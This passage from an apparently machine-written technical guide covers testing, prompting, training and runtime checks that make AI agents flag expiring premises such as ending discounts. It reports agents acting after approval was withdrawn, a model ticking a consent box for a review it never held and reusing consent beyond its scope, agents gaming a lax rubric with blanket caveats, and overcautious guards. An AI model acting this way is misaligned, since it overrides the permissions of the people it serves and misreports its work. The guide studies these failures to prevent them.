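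The tester should also decide in advance what to do when people disagree. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found agreement between LLM judges and experts ranging from 66% to 96% in 13 studies. One LLM judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51%.

Agreement among judge models can't replace human labels. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the parts of a rubric that five judges disagreed about most. This can make the judges agree more with each other without making them agree more with people. On two of the three datasets, neither kind of agreement improved by the amount the researchers had set in advance.

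Human labels also allow a correction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the judge's sensitivity, the share of good replies it accepts, and its specificity, the share of bad replies it rejects:

corrected rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 85% produced the 62% figure. The corrected rate is 0.47 / 0.80, or about 59%. In every 100 replies, the judge accepted about 56 of the 59 real flags and 6 of the 41 other replies. The confidence interval must also widen, because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a weaker judge, the tester needs about 200 human-labelled replies to get an interval narrower than 10 points, no matter how many replies the judge labels.

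Those human labels have to cover every agent being compared. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured one judge on biology questions and found that the formula's denominator was about 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. Dividing by 0.09 turns a one-point error in the judge's rate into an error of about 11 points. Fiedler also found a case where applying the same correction to two models made the better one look worse, with apparent confidence.

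Tests should include many replies that call for no flag. In the smaller set of *Before You Continue*, kappa between the annotator and the final labels was 0.77 for violations but 0.33 for cases where the action was allowed, although the second figure is based on only 30 replies. Most real decisions are harmless, so errors on these cases strongly affect the share of flags that are correct.

### When a good score misleads

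A test with four equal versions has far more material expiries than ordinary work does. With the invented agent's rates unchanged, the share of right flags depends heavily on how common material expiries are:

| Decisions with a material expiry | Right flags per 1,000 | False flags per 1,000 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, as in the test | 155 | 135 | 53% |
| 10% | 62 | 162 | 28% |
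| 5% | 31 | 171 | 15% |

The mix of harmless cases also affects the false-flag rate. An overall rate of 18% could be the average of 45% when the price change makes no difference, 8% when it falls after the two years, and 1% when there is no change. If the 900 harmless decisions in real use split into 100, 200 and 600 of these, the agent would raise 67 false flags instead of the 162 expected from the 18% rate, and 48% of its flags would be right. The tester should therefore report a rate for each version, then label a sample of real requests to find out how common each one is.

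The test shouldn't make dates prominent, because that would hide the failure it is meant to measure. In tests by Su and colleagues, models stopped treating past appointments as upcoming once a note compared the two dates for them, so the supplier's page shouldn't make that comparison for the agent. The price change should appear where real suppliers put it, such as in a separate order form, with the usual amount of other text.

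Real users also ask for several things at once. When Zhang and colleagues added another request to the final message in TriggerBench, the rate at which GPT-4o gave needed reminders fell from 63% to 22%, and the rate for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort fell from 98% to 92%. A tester can create the same kind of distraction by asking the agent to both choose a supplier and draft the email to the finance team.

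A rubric can also reward any caveat at all. Consider the reply "Choose A, but check the terms, because prices may change." A lax judge might accept it as a flag in the material version and ignore it as harmless politeness in the other three. An agent that ended every reply this way would then get a perfect score for flags without opening A's price page. Before running any agent, the tester should score that reply and check that it counts as a miss in the material version.

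## Teaching the behaviour by instruction and by training

When an agent can find out when supplier A's discount ends but mentions it only if asked, the easiest remedy is to instruct it to look for end dates. Anyone who runs an agent can add such an instruction in minutes. Training takes more work and needs examples, but it can make the agent look for end dates without the instruction. Researchers have tested both remedies on related problems, though not on warnings about a known future end date.

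### Where to put the reminder

*Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence on where to put a reminder. Zhang gave agents short stories in which they could read records about the past and then travel back once to change it. Whatever an agent had read stayed true, so reading a record could make a change impossible. In one story, a dance troupe needs a golden dragon head that had a 70% chance of being left behind when the van departed. An agent that travels back without checking can load the head onto the van. If it first looks at a photo taken after the van left, it will probably see the head still on its stand, and can then no longer load it. Looking at the photo cuts the chance of success from 100% to 30%.

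Zhang wrote 60 such stories and ran five models on them for a total of 20,520 attempts. In 30 stories, the agent should leave one harmful record unread. In the other 30, it needs to read a particular record to do well, so an agent can't succeed everywhere by refusing to look. These are the shares of attempts in which each model read the harmful record:

| Model | Rule only | One reminder after the rule | Reminder under every record | Note saying what each record locks |
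|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 14% | 3% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 27% | 6% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 27% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 71% | 70% | 81% |

The models were reminded only that "reading a record can make some changes impossible", which already follows from the rule. A single reminder removed about a third of Luna's errors and half of Haiku's and Sonnet's. Repeating it under every record removed most of their errors, and notes that named the locked fact did no better. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet could evidently work out what a record would lock, but they did so reliably only when a reminder appeared beside the record. They also kept reading the records they needed. GPT-4o-mini didn't improve with any of the reminders.

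The three models that improved could already apply the rule, but they applied it too late, much as an agent might calculate A's price rise correctly only after the company asks about it. After reading a harmful record, Haiku and Luna almost never attempted the blocked change, and when Sonnet attempted it, it nearly always wrote in its reply that the change would fail.

In Zhang's stories, though, the agent loses an option by reading a record, so it should read less. Here the agent should read more, since A's discount ends on 1 July 2027 whether or not it opens the price page. The percentages therefore don't predict how many missed flags a reminder would prevent. The experiment does suggest trying a reminder next to each fact the agent collects, as well as one in its standing instructions. For example, the tool that opens web pages could add this line to every result: "Check how long these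 facts will stay true and how long the user needs them to."

Zhang suggests something similar, attaching reminders to the descriptions of an agent's tools, but didn't test it and cites another benchmark where hints in tool documentation had no measurable effect. It is unclear whether the reminders under each record worked because of their position or their repetition. Zhang also didn't test those reminders on the stories where a record locks something but is still worth reading. That test would have shown whether they make agents too cautious, which for expiring premises would mean raising false flags.

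The rule's wording also affects error rates. When Zhang paraphrased the rule without changing its meaning, Luna's error rate fell from 39% to 25%, while Sonnet's rose from 56% to 77%.

### A sample instruction

A vague reminder about time may have no effect. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents look facts up again when they need to. These facts may have changed since the agent last checked, but they have no known end date. For example, an agent that retrieved a share price or a list of United Nations members earlier in the conversation must decide whether to answer from that result or call the tool again.

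Cheng and colleagues built 1,864 conversations from 76 scenarios and gave each one three different time gaps before the last question. The gaps were around three minutes, three days and three months for slow-changing facts, and from seconds to hours for the fastest-changing ones. At least five people judged each case, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases where the judges clearly favoured one option. A model's score averages how often it calls the tool when people want it to and how often it refrains when they don't, so random guessing scores 50%.

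None of the 18 models scored above 65%, even with a timestamp on every message. Timestamps led most models to make more tool calls in both kinds of case, so these models became more cautious but not much more selective.

Cheng and colleagues then told the models that the environment might change and that they should be aware of the time elapsed, which had little or no effect. A longer prompt added worked examples. In one, an agent that has measured wet soil doesn't need to measure it again after five minutes but does after four days. The examples substantially improved the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini but hardly helped most of the others.

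There is also some evidence about phrasing. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, asked models to answer as of an earlier date without using later information. Models obeyed "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" better than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and they obeyed either sentence better when it came before the question than after it. An instruction about expiring premises should therefore state the comparison to make, give an example, and come before the request. Here is one to try:

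> Before you recommend or do anything that will have effects after today, write down when its last intended effect ends. If you don't know and the answer could change your choice, ask the user. Then list the facts your choice depends on, with the date each one stops being true. Check the terms, order forms and account records too. If you have a start date and a duration, calculate the end date. If you can't find a date, write "none found" and don't guess. If a fact stops being true before the last effect ends, write down the gap between the two dates, then choose again using what will be true during the gap. If your choice changes or someone will need to act, tell the user what ends, when it ends, what follows, and the last day to act. Otherwise don't warn the user, but include any price change in the total. For example, suppose a phone plan costs $20 a month for three months and $35 after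 that. For a two-month stay, the total is $40 and no warning is needed. For a year, the total is $375, so compare that with the other plans.

For the supplier decision, the agent's list might look like this:

| Premise | Lapse date | Needed until | Gap | Choice after accounting for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A can provide the service | None found | End of December 2028 | Unknown | A |
| A charges $80 a month | 1 July 2027 | End of December 2028 | 18 months | B, which is $360 cheaper |

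The third step makes the agent write out the comparison because supplying only the date still left many errors in Su and colleagues' appointment experiments. The fourth step and the two-month example are meant to limit false flags. Nobody has tested this instruction, so its author should run the matched test versions without it, with it, and with an extra reminder on each tool result. A model that responds as GPT-4o-mini did in Zhang's stories may need to be trained or replaced.

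### What training can add

For most models that Cheng and colleagues tried, training worked much better than prompting. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. In their version, the quantity to minimise for each pair is

−log σ(β × (*g*₁ − *g*₂) − δ).

Here *g*₁ measures, on a log scale, how much more likely the preferred reply is under the model being trained than under a reference copy, and *g*₂ measures the same for the rejected reply. The constant β sets the scale, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as *g*₁ − *g*₂ grows.

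The margin δ depends on how strongly the judges agreed. They answered on a scale from 0 to 3, with 1.5 as a tie, and δ is the distance between their average and 1.5. If all the judges give the same extreme answer, 0 or 3, δ is 1.5 and the model has to separate the two replies widely. An average of 1.6 gives a δ of only 0.1.

Cheng and colleagues trained five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 50 scenarios and tested them on the other 26. All five improved greatly, which shows that the training carried over to new scenarios. But the models only had to decide whether to call a tool. To flag an expiring premise, an agent must also find a date, connect it to a commitment and explain the result.

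Ding and colleagues used a training method that may suit flags better. When asked to describe Twitter as of May 2015, models mention Elon Musk's purchase, which is true but didn't happen until 2022. The right answer depends on the date in the question. The supplier decision depends on time in the same way, because "choose A" is right for eight months but wrong for 24.

Training a model to imitate correct answers doesn't teach it to make this comparison. Ding and colleagues therefore trained models to criticise answers. Each example contained a question, a cutoff date and a possible answer, and the model learned to explain whether the answer used information from after the cutoff and then give a verdict. A stronger model wrote the example critiques. For questions about single events, the researchers set the cutoff 1, 14 or 30 days before the event and varied how the prompt stated the cutoff,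 which made 12 versions of each question. After training, the model answered questions without writing a critique first.

The table shows how often two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model revealed an outcome from after the cutoff:

| Method | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 76.8% | 69.8% |
| Prompt for step-by-step reasoning | 56.0% | 62.2% |
| Prompt to check its own answer | 29.5% | 15.2% |
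| Examples in the prompt | 21.8% | 19.2% |
| Training on correct answers | 35.5% | 20.8% |
| Training on critiques | 0.8% | 5.8% |

This measure counts only leaks, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score. A second task, writing encyclopedia-style text as of a given date, also measured accuracy. On that task, critique training reduced the smaller model's leaks from 21.8% to 14.0% and raised its accuracy from 61.7% to 66.2%, so the model hadn't simply learned to say less. When Ding and colleagues replaced the critiques with general fact-checking that ignored the cutoff, the leak rate was 22.0%, about the same as without training.

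These models learned to leave out facts from after a date, whereas an agent that flags expiring premises has to include them. A critique used to teach flagging would cover whether a recommendation holds for the whole reliance period. For "Choose A, it costs $80 a month", it could read, "The $80 price ends on 1 July 2027, but the contract runs for another 18 months. Over the full term A costs $360 more than B, so it is the wrong choice." The next example could use the same reply and price page for a company that needs the service for six months, in which case the reply would pass.

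Developers can also train a model to behave as though it had received a reminder. Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026) did this in *OPRD* for coding agents that overlook information they already have, such as an error message. They started with two copies of the same model, a student and a teacher. The student attempted a task without reminders. If it failed, the researchers reminded the teacher of what the student had overlooked, and the teacher calculated the probability of each next word at every point in the student's attempt. The researchers then trained the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. When the student succeeded, they trained it on its own attempt instead.

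With the full training programme, a 4-billion-parameter model completed an average of 47.9% of tasks across three coding benchmarks, up from 36.6%. Its errors on 200 validation tasks fell from 446 to 222, and it needed no reminders after training. When Luo and colleagues gave models reminders directly, reminders about the next decision generally helped more than those about the whole task, which is consistent with Zhang's results.

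This method needs a teacher model that follows reminders. Training on examples of following instructions raised the share of reminders the model followed from 49% to 77%, and skipping that stage lowered the final score by 3.6 points. A model that ignores the sample instruction would therefore be a poor teacher for this behaviour.

### Describing the future before choosing

An agent might also notice that a premise will expire if it first described what would happen after its decision. Giving it a tool for this isn't enough, because it may not use the tool. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try out actions in a simulator before taking them. On questions about images, five of the models used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases. On games, navigation and robot tasks, usage ranged from 7% for a small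 Qwen model to almost 100% for Llama-4-Maverick.

Using the simulator more often didn't improve results. With it available, Llama-4-Maverick's success rate on these tasks fell from 35% to 27%, while GPT-5, which used it on 21% of tasks, went from 47% to 48%. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment on these tasks, so it wasn't at fault. The agents often replanned repeatedly or misread what they saw. When Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate every action first, average performance dropped further.

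The sample instruction may have the same problem, since it also forces the agent to look ahead every time. Adding up 24 monthly payments is easier than interpreting a simulated robot arm, but a tester should still check that the instruction doesn't make the agent's recommendations worse.

Agents may do better if developers train the prediction and the decision together. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a separate guard model that watches an agent and can block its next action. In their example, an agent sets up graphics software that depends on a certain driver. Later it plans to install a newer driver for another job, which would break the earlier setup. The guard can spot the problem only if it remembers that the graphics software depends on the old driver.

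At each step, the guard writes a short summary of what is likely to happen next and then judges whether the agent should continue. Xiong and colleagues trained the guard on 75,180 partial records of simulated tasks whose later events were known. Half the reward for each summary was for matching those events, and half was for leading to the right judgment.

Across four benchmarks, attacks or unsafe actions got past the guard in 7.1% of cases on average, compared with 23.0% for six other defences and 39.7% with no guard. On the benchmark that also measured harmless tasks, agents completed 68.0% of them with or without the guard. Leaving out the training in prediction raised the failure rate on three of the benchmarks from 7.2% to 14.9%, and agents then completed 52.6% of the harmless tasks. When Xiong and colleagues gave the guard a summary of what actually happened next, the failure rate was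 5.2%, so better predictions would help somewhat.

The guard has to predict what will happen next, but with an expiring premise, part of that is already known. The program that writes A's price page could also write the correct summary: "From July 2027, the company pays $120 a month, $25 more than B charges." A developer could train an agent to produce that sentence before choosing. But the guard's training covered malicious requests and careless actions, and it is mainly meant to stop an agent, so its results don't show that the same training would produce useful warnings.

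### A proposed training recipe

No one appears to have published a training run that teaches agents to flag expiring premises. The four-stage recipe below is a proposal that combines methods from related tasks. A developer can stop as soon as the agent does well enough on stories it hasn't seen.

In the first stage, a program generates matched versions like those in the test, but with different stories. The data should cover age limits, visas, access tokens, warranties and similar premises as well as prices. The program should record the period in which a flag would be useful rather than a single correct moment. In the supplier story, this period runs from 10 December, when the agent reads the terms, to 18 December, when the company signs. *ProActor* (2026) describes labels of this kind for agents that act without being asked.

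Real documents can add variety, but someone has to label their lapse dates. Chao and colleagues give a prompt that could be adapted for this. It instructs a model to calculate an end date from a stated duration, use common sense for temporary conditions, and choose a date far in the future for permanent ones. However, it also instructs the model to give the latest plausible date, so many warnings would come too late. It is safer to train flags using only dates that the documents state or imply, and to label the rest as unknown.

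The next stage is training on example answers. The developer runs the model with the sample instruction, keeps the replies that pass a program's checks on the choice, date and total, and then trains the model on those replies with the instruction removed. This stage can also include critiques in the style of Ding and colleagues. *MMDuet2* (2025) describes a model that comments on video as it plays. After supervised training, it commented too rarely, possibly because the right output for most of the training examples was no reply. An agent may likewise learn to flag too rarely if only one in four examples contains a flag, so this stage could use equal numbers of examples with and without flags.

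In the third stage, the developer trains the model on preference pairs, such as these:

| Situation | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months, price rises to $120 | "A's price rises to $120 on 1 July 2027. Over two years A costs $2,640 and B $2,280, so choose B." | "Choose A. It costs $80 a month and B costs $95." |
| 24 months, price rises to $120 | The same reply | "Choose A, but check the terms, because prices may change." |
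| 24 months, price rises to $90 | "Choose A. It costs $2,100 over two years and B costs $2,280." | "A's price rises in July, so think twice before signing." |
| 8 months, price rises to $120 | "Choose A. It costs $720 in total and B costs $760." | "Choose B, because A's price rises by half in July." |

The last two rows matter as much as the first two, because without them the model could learn that the reply with a warning is always better. If people disagree about whether an expiry deserves a flag, the margin from Cheng and colleagues keeps that pair from influencing the model too strongly.

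The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the agent works through whole tasks with its tools and is rewarded for the result. This can teach habits that no example demonstrates. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) describes a legal research agent trained on questions tied to particular dates, with rewards for correct outcomes but no guidance on how to write searches. In the evaluation, it included a time reference in 502 searches on familiar kinds of questions and 537 on unfamiliar ones. Other agents with the same underlying model and system prompt did so in 97 to 227 searches. This suggests that an agent could learn to look for a discount's terms because doing so leads to better recommendations, although the legal agent dealt with the law as it stood at a given time, not with future end dates.

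For short-lived permissions, developers could also train agents on failure records from ContractBench, as Wang and colleagues suggest. A program in the benchmark detects when an agent has used an expired link and records the type of failure. Wang and colleagues also found that results on the benchmark didn't improve steadily with larger models or more training after the initial stage. A developer should therefore rerun the flag test after every training stage instead of assuming that each one helps.

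### Setting the reward

A simple reward gives the agent +1 for a correct flag, −1 for a missed one and −0.5 for a false flag. Staying silent when no flag is needed earns 0. If the agent thinks an expiry has probability *p* of being material, its expected reward for flagging is

*p* − 0.5 × (1 − *p*) = 1.5*p* − 0.5,

and its expected reward for silence is −*p*. Flagging is better when 1.5*p* − 0.5 exceeds −*p*, which means *p* is above 20%. With a penalty of −2 for a false flag, the expected reward for flagging becomes 3*p* − 2, and the threshold rises to 50%. In general, if a false flag costs *f* and the other values stay the same, the threshold is *f* / (*f* + 2).

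The right threshold depends on what is at stake. Suppose a correct flag saves the company $180 on average and every flag costs $17 of attention. Flagging is then worthwhile when the chance that the flag is correct is above about 9%, which corresponds to a penalty of roughly 0.2. When more is at stake, a developer could raise the values for correct and missed flags in proportion to the loss.

The threshold should rarely matter when the agent has all the facts. With both price pages and the length of the contract, it can work out whether the expiry is material, so *p* is close to 0 or 1. If A's later price is missing, the agent can do better by looking it up than by guessing. Suppose a lookup deducts 0.1 from the reward and the agent then always responds correctly. Its expected reward is *p* − 0.1, which is higher than for either flagging or silence when *p* is between 5% and 80%. A reward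 that leaves out this option would train the agent to warn about things it could have checked. The small deduction discourages endless checking, which Qian and colleagues also propose to address with penalties for repeated simulator calls.

The mix of training cases affects which shortcut pays best. These are the average rewards for an agent that can't tell the cases apart:

| Share of cases with a material expiry | Always flag, false flag −0.5 | Always flag, false flag −2 | Never flag |
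|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.25 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 25% | −0.13 | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| 10% | −0.35 | −1.70 | −0.10 |

With the smaller penalty and four equal versions of each story, flagging everything earns more than flagging nothing. The agent would earn +0.25 for responding correctly each time, but early in training it may learn to flag everything instead. With the larger penalty, it may learn to flag nothing. The agent may also come to expect material expiries as often as they appear in its training, so the last part of training should use a mix closer to real requests.

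The penalty has to apply to each false flag, not to each reply. Suppose a reply lists ten dates, of which one matters. With a single penalty per reply, it scores 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, so the model is rewarded for listing every date. With a penalty for each of the nine needless flags, it scores 1 − 4.5 = −3.5. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) addresses a similar problem in training a model to ask useful questions. For this part of the reward, a reply with exactly one question gets full credit, two questions get half, and more get nothing, so the model can't ask many questions in the hope that one is useful. A strict limit of one would be wrong for flags because some decisions have two expiry dates that matter.

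A half-finished flag, such as "The $80 price applies for the first six months", leaves out the consequence. It should earn −1 when a full flag is needed, like any other miss. If it earned 0 in the material version and incurred no penalty in the others, the agent would score better by adding such a sentence everywhere than by staying silent.

A program can check the choice, the date and the total, but judging whether a warning is useful takes a person or another model. *PASK* (2026) combines rules with a judge model for an assistant that offers help without being asked: the rules check the format and timing, and the judge model scores, among other things, whether the help was necessary. For flags, the program's result should take priority when it conflicts with the judge's, since an agent can learn to write warnings that only sound necessary. The recommendation also needs its own reward, or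 the agent could give a perfect flag and still recommend the more expensive supplier.

### How the training can go wrong

If an agent learns to flag everything, false flags will rise along with correct ones in the matched test, and needless warnings will appear in everyday requests that involve no commitment. Xiong and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they changed their guard's reward so that reaching the right judgment counted for three quarters of the summary's score. Failures fell from 7.2% to 3.4%, but the share of harmless tasks that agents completed also fell, from 68.0% to 46.4%. An agent can also become too cautious without giving any warnings, by always choosing the supplier with the fixed price, and the eight-month version reveals this.

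The agent may learn to react to words such as "introductory" or "until" instead of comparing dates. A tester can check for this by changing the words while keeping the dates, then changing the dates while keeping the words. An agent that has learned to compare dates will respond only to the second change. The training data can discourage the shortcut by using "introductory" on many pages where no expiry affects the decision and leaving it out of many pages where one does.

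Ding and colleagues ran a partial check of this kind. They trained the smaller model on one way of stating the cutoff and tested it on another. Its leak rate on questions rose from at most 1.0% to at most 4.5%, still far below the 76.8% without training. This is encouraging, but they varied only the phrasing and position of one sentence, and contracts differ much more than that.

The hardest problem is probably getting an agent to flag kinds of premise that never appeared in training. An agent trained on prices might handle a warranty well, because both have a stated duration, and still miss the age limit on the freelancer's health cover, which its documents may not mention. To detect this, the developer needs to keep whole kinds of premise out of training, such as every story about age limits, and compare the agent's results on those with its results on familiar kinds. Holding back only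 some price pages for the final test won't reveal the problem.

If the agent does badly on the new kind, the developer can choose a remedy by asking it directly about the expiry. If the agent answers correctly, more varied stories may help. If it doesn't, it probably hasn't learned the rule, and giving it a way to look up current rules is likely to help more than further training on flags.

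## Checking premises before the agent acts

Instructions and training both rely on the model to notice and mention an expiry. An ordinary program can do part of this work, because comparing two dates takes no judgment. The program sits between the agent and its tools and looks up the facts behind an action before the action goes through. It can let the action proceed, stop it, or send the user a warning that the model left out. The program can do this only if the facts and their dates are on record.

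### A dated record for each premise

While it compares the suppliers on 10 December, the agent could save this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Premise | A charges $80 a month |
| Source | The line under the table on A's price page |
| True from | 1 January 2027 |
| True until | 1 July 2027 |
| Learned on | 10 December 2026 |
| Needed until | 31 December 2028 |
| Action that depends on it | Signing A's 24-month contract |
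| Last day to change course | 18 December 2026 |

The last row, the revision deadline, is one of Merimi and colleagues' six timestamps. Most of the other fields appear in *Time and Space* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a design for personal assistants. The design records when a fact holds separately from when the system learned it. Someone who buys a ticket on 26 January for a journey on 28 January knows about the trip before it happens, while a photo from 2023 may reach the system a year late. In the supplier story, the "learned on" date would show whether the agent already knew that the discount would end when it recommended A.

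The design has no "needed until" field. Only the search part of the system has been built. The part that stores dated facts is specified but not implemented or tested.

Some databases store both when a fact is true, called valid time, and when it was recorded, called transaction time. This lets a system distinguish a change in the world from a mistake in the record. *TGMS* (2026) describes such a database for agents, with separate operations for the two cases. If A ends the discount early, on 1 April, the system ends the fact's valid time on that day, and the old record remains correct for January to March. If the agent had misread "month 6" as "month 16", the system would replace the record and keep the faulty version for reference. The end date changes in both cases, but the advice on 10 December was based on an error only if the agent misread the month.

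An end-date field helps only if someone fills it in. In *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026), valid time typically starts when the system observed the fact, such as the date of a conversation, and an empty end date means that the fact still holds. An agent that did the same would store the discount as true from 10 December with no end date, and would lose the detail about month 6.

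One premise can also depend on another. "A costs less than B" follows from both suppliers' prices, and in Abouzahra's benchmark a derived premise becomes invalid when its source does. The record for the comparison should therefore link to both prices and carry the earlier of their expiry dates until the agent has calculated the totals for the whole term.

### Why agents shouldn't choose what to check

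An agent with good records may still fail to check the relevant one. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six one-line memories and let them look up the sources of two. According to one memory, a targeted discount had hurt customer retention and nobody should use it again. A newer record withdrew that ban. The agents then had to respond to a competitor's price cut, and the discount was the tempting option. An agent that looked up the ban's source would also see the withdrawal.

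In two runs with six Claude and GPT models, the agents looked up that source in 20% and 23% of episodes. When Nakayashiki replaced the ban in the memory with a neutral statement, they looked it up in 67% and 73%. The agents checked the memory less often when it contained a restriction that seemed settled. Even when the newer record had withdrawn the ban, they followed the ban in 77.3% and 74.7% of episodes. In a version about choosing a vendor, they also did so in 74.7%. Ten other models made outdated decisions somewhat less often, in 63% of episodes.

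Nakayashiki then swapped one of the agent's two lookups for the source of the ban. In the first run, this raised the number of decisions that matched the current record from 34 to 145 out of 150. A developer couldn't deploy this swap, because it requires knowing in advance which record matters, but it does measure the damage from the agent's poor choices of what to look up. In a related experiment, a one-sentence instruction to prefer memories that limit one of the options worked just as well, raising the number from 16 to 150 out of 150. The outdated ban in that experiment also applied to the most tempting option, so the instruction may help less when the outdated memory concerns something else. Adding the date of the latest source to each memory made no clear difference.

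These were stale premises, and the agents had to ration their lookups. A program that compares stored dates has much less need to ration, since it can check thousands of records in the time a model takes to write a word. Rereading the original sources still takes time and money.

Knowing a rule doesn't guarantee that an agent will apply it. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases, each based on a real case in which an advocate helped a patient get care. The agent needs the patient's consent before it shares records or acts for the patient, and it can open a guide that explains this. On average, agents acted without the necessary permission in 29% of the runs in which they read the guide, compared with 39% of the runs in which they didn't. The agents chose whether to read it, so the guide may not have caused the difference. Agents broke at least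 one rule in 254 of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome.

In one run, Claude Opus 5 got a patient's consent to contact his primary care office. It then ticked a box on the consent form to confirm that he had reviewed when the authority would end and how to revoke it, although it had never asked him about either. Later it booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic and cited the consent he had given for the primary care office. The benchmark's grading program caught both errors by comparing each action with the permissions and evidence on record, and a program that can make this comparison could also refuse the action.

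### Which changes should stop an £80 refund

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes selective revalidation, which rechecks only the premises that a change could affect. Restarting the agent whenever any recorded fact changed would be more cautious, but most changes don't matter to the decision.

In their example, an agent proposes an £80 refund and waits for approval. The refund rests on five premises: the order has arrived, the item is defective, nobody has refunded it yet, £80 is within the agent's limit of £100, and the agent has authority to issue refunds. The system then works as follows:

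1. When the agent reads a fact, the system saves its value and version number.
2. Each premise has a test that a program can run, such as "the amount is no more than the limit". The system links the test to the facts it uses and to the refund.
3. When a fact changes, and again just before the refund goes out, the system follows the links from the changed facts to the premises that depend on them.
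4. It runs those tests again and acts on the most serious result.

| Change while the refund waits | What happens to the premises | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | None depends on it | Update the name and continue |
| The limit falls to £90 | £80 is still within the limit | Keep the refund |
| The record now shows no defect | "The item is defective" fails | Plan again |
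| The limit falls to £50 | £80 is over the limit | Block the refund |
| Another worker issues the refund | "Nobody has refunded it" fails | Block the refund |

The new name and the £90 limit shouldn't stop the refund, but the other changes should. If the item turns out not to be defective, the agent may still be able to help the customer in another way, so it makes a new plan. The system blocks the refund outright when it would exceed the agent's authority or pay the customer twice.

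In 210,000 runs of 15 cases about refunds, cloud repairs and purchasing, the system always gave the result the developers had specified. An alternative that replanned after every change did so needlessly in all 84,000 runs where the change was harmless. The tests show that the system follows its rules quickly and correctly, but not whether an agent can find the right premises, because Lyu and colleagues wrote the premises themselves and ran no language model.

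The method also needs an addition for expiring premises, because it starts from facts whose stored versions have changed, and nobody edits a permission when its end date arrives. If the agent's authority to issue refunds ended on Friday, the stored record would be the same on Monday. The developer therefore has to treat the current date as one of the facts behind the premise, so that a new day triggers the test.

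A premise can also expire between the check and the refund. Lyu and colleagues tested this by changing the refund policy just after the agent's system had checked it. The refund went through in all 100 repetitions when the shop's system confirmed only that the order was unchanged, but the system refused all 100 when it also confirmed the policy's version as part of the same operation.

### Permission at the moment of the effect

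*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines *commit-time authorization* as a rule that an action may take effect only if at least one complete justification is valid at that moment. The justification includes a permission still in force for this exact action, current versions of the facts behind it, and proof that any earlier steps have finished. The chosen way of carrying out the action must also still be available.

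Suppose an agent prepares a software release with one approval, which the owner then withdraws. The software and its destination haven't changed, so a check for changed files passes and the release succeeds without permission. Under commit-time authorization, the release system would check for a current approval, find none, and block the release.

The premises that permit an action must all belong to the same justification. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket is updated to version 8, and a manager approves a change to that version (approval 4) but then withdraws the approval. A program that checks separately for an active approval and the current version will find approval 3 and version 8, and wrongly combine them into permission for the change. But if one approval has lapsed and another fully covers the same action, the action can go ahead.

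Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models notice such changes themselves. The prompt told them to act only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. The owner changed one of these partway through the task. The table shows how often the models completed the task without authorization.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Tool for checking status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
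| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some requests. In many runs without a signal, the model had no way to discover the change, so the first column overstates how careless the models were. Even when the models could have discovered it with their ordinary tools, all five went ahead in more than half of the runs. A notice was enough for the three strongest models. When the models had a status tool, only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used it after the change.

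A notice can't help if the owner withdraws permission after the model's last check, so the service that carries out the action has to make the final check. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, an approval had expired. One service published anyway because it checked only whether the resource had changed, while another also checked the approval and refused.

An agent can continue a task after a service rejects one of its actions. In a set of coding tasks, the owner withdrew approval to publish to the live site without telling the agent, and the service rejected the attempt to publish there. GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models then published to a separately approved test site in 11 of 12 runs, as their instructions allowed.

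### Repairing a wrong record

Blocking an action leaves the wrong record in place, where it can mislead the agent again. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng et al., 2026) describes a system that also corrects the record. In the paper's example, a coding agent plans to overwrite the history of a branch (a separate line of work in a code repository) because its memory contains an outdated note that the branch is unprotected. The repository's policy now forbids that overwrite.

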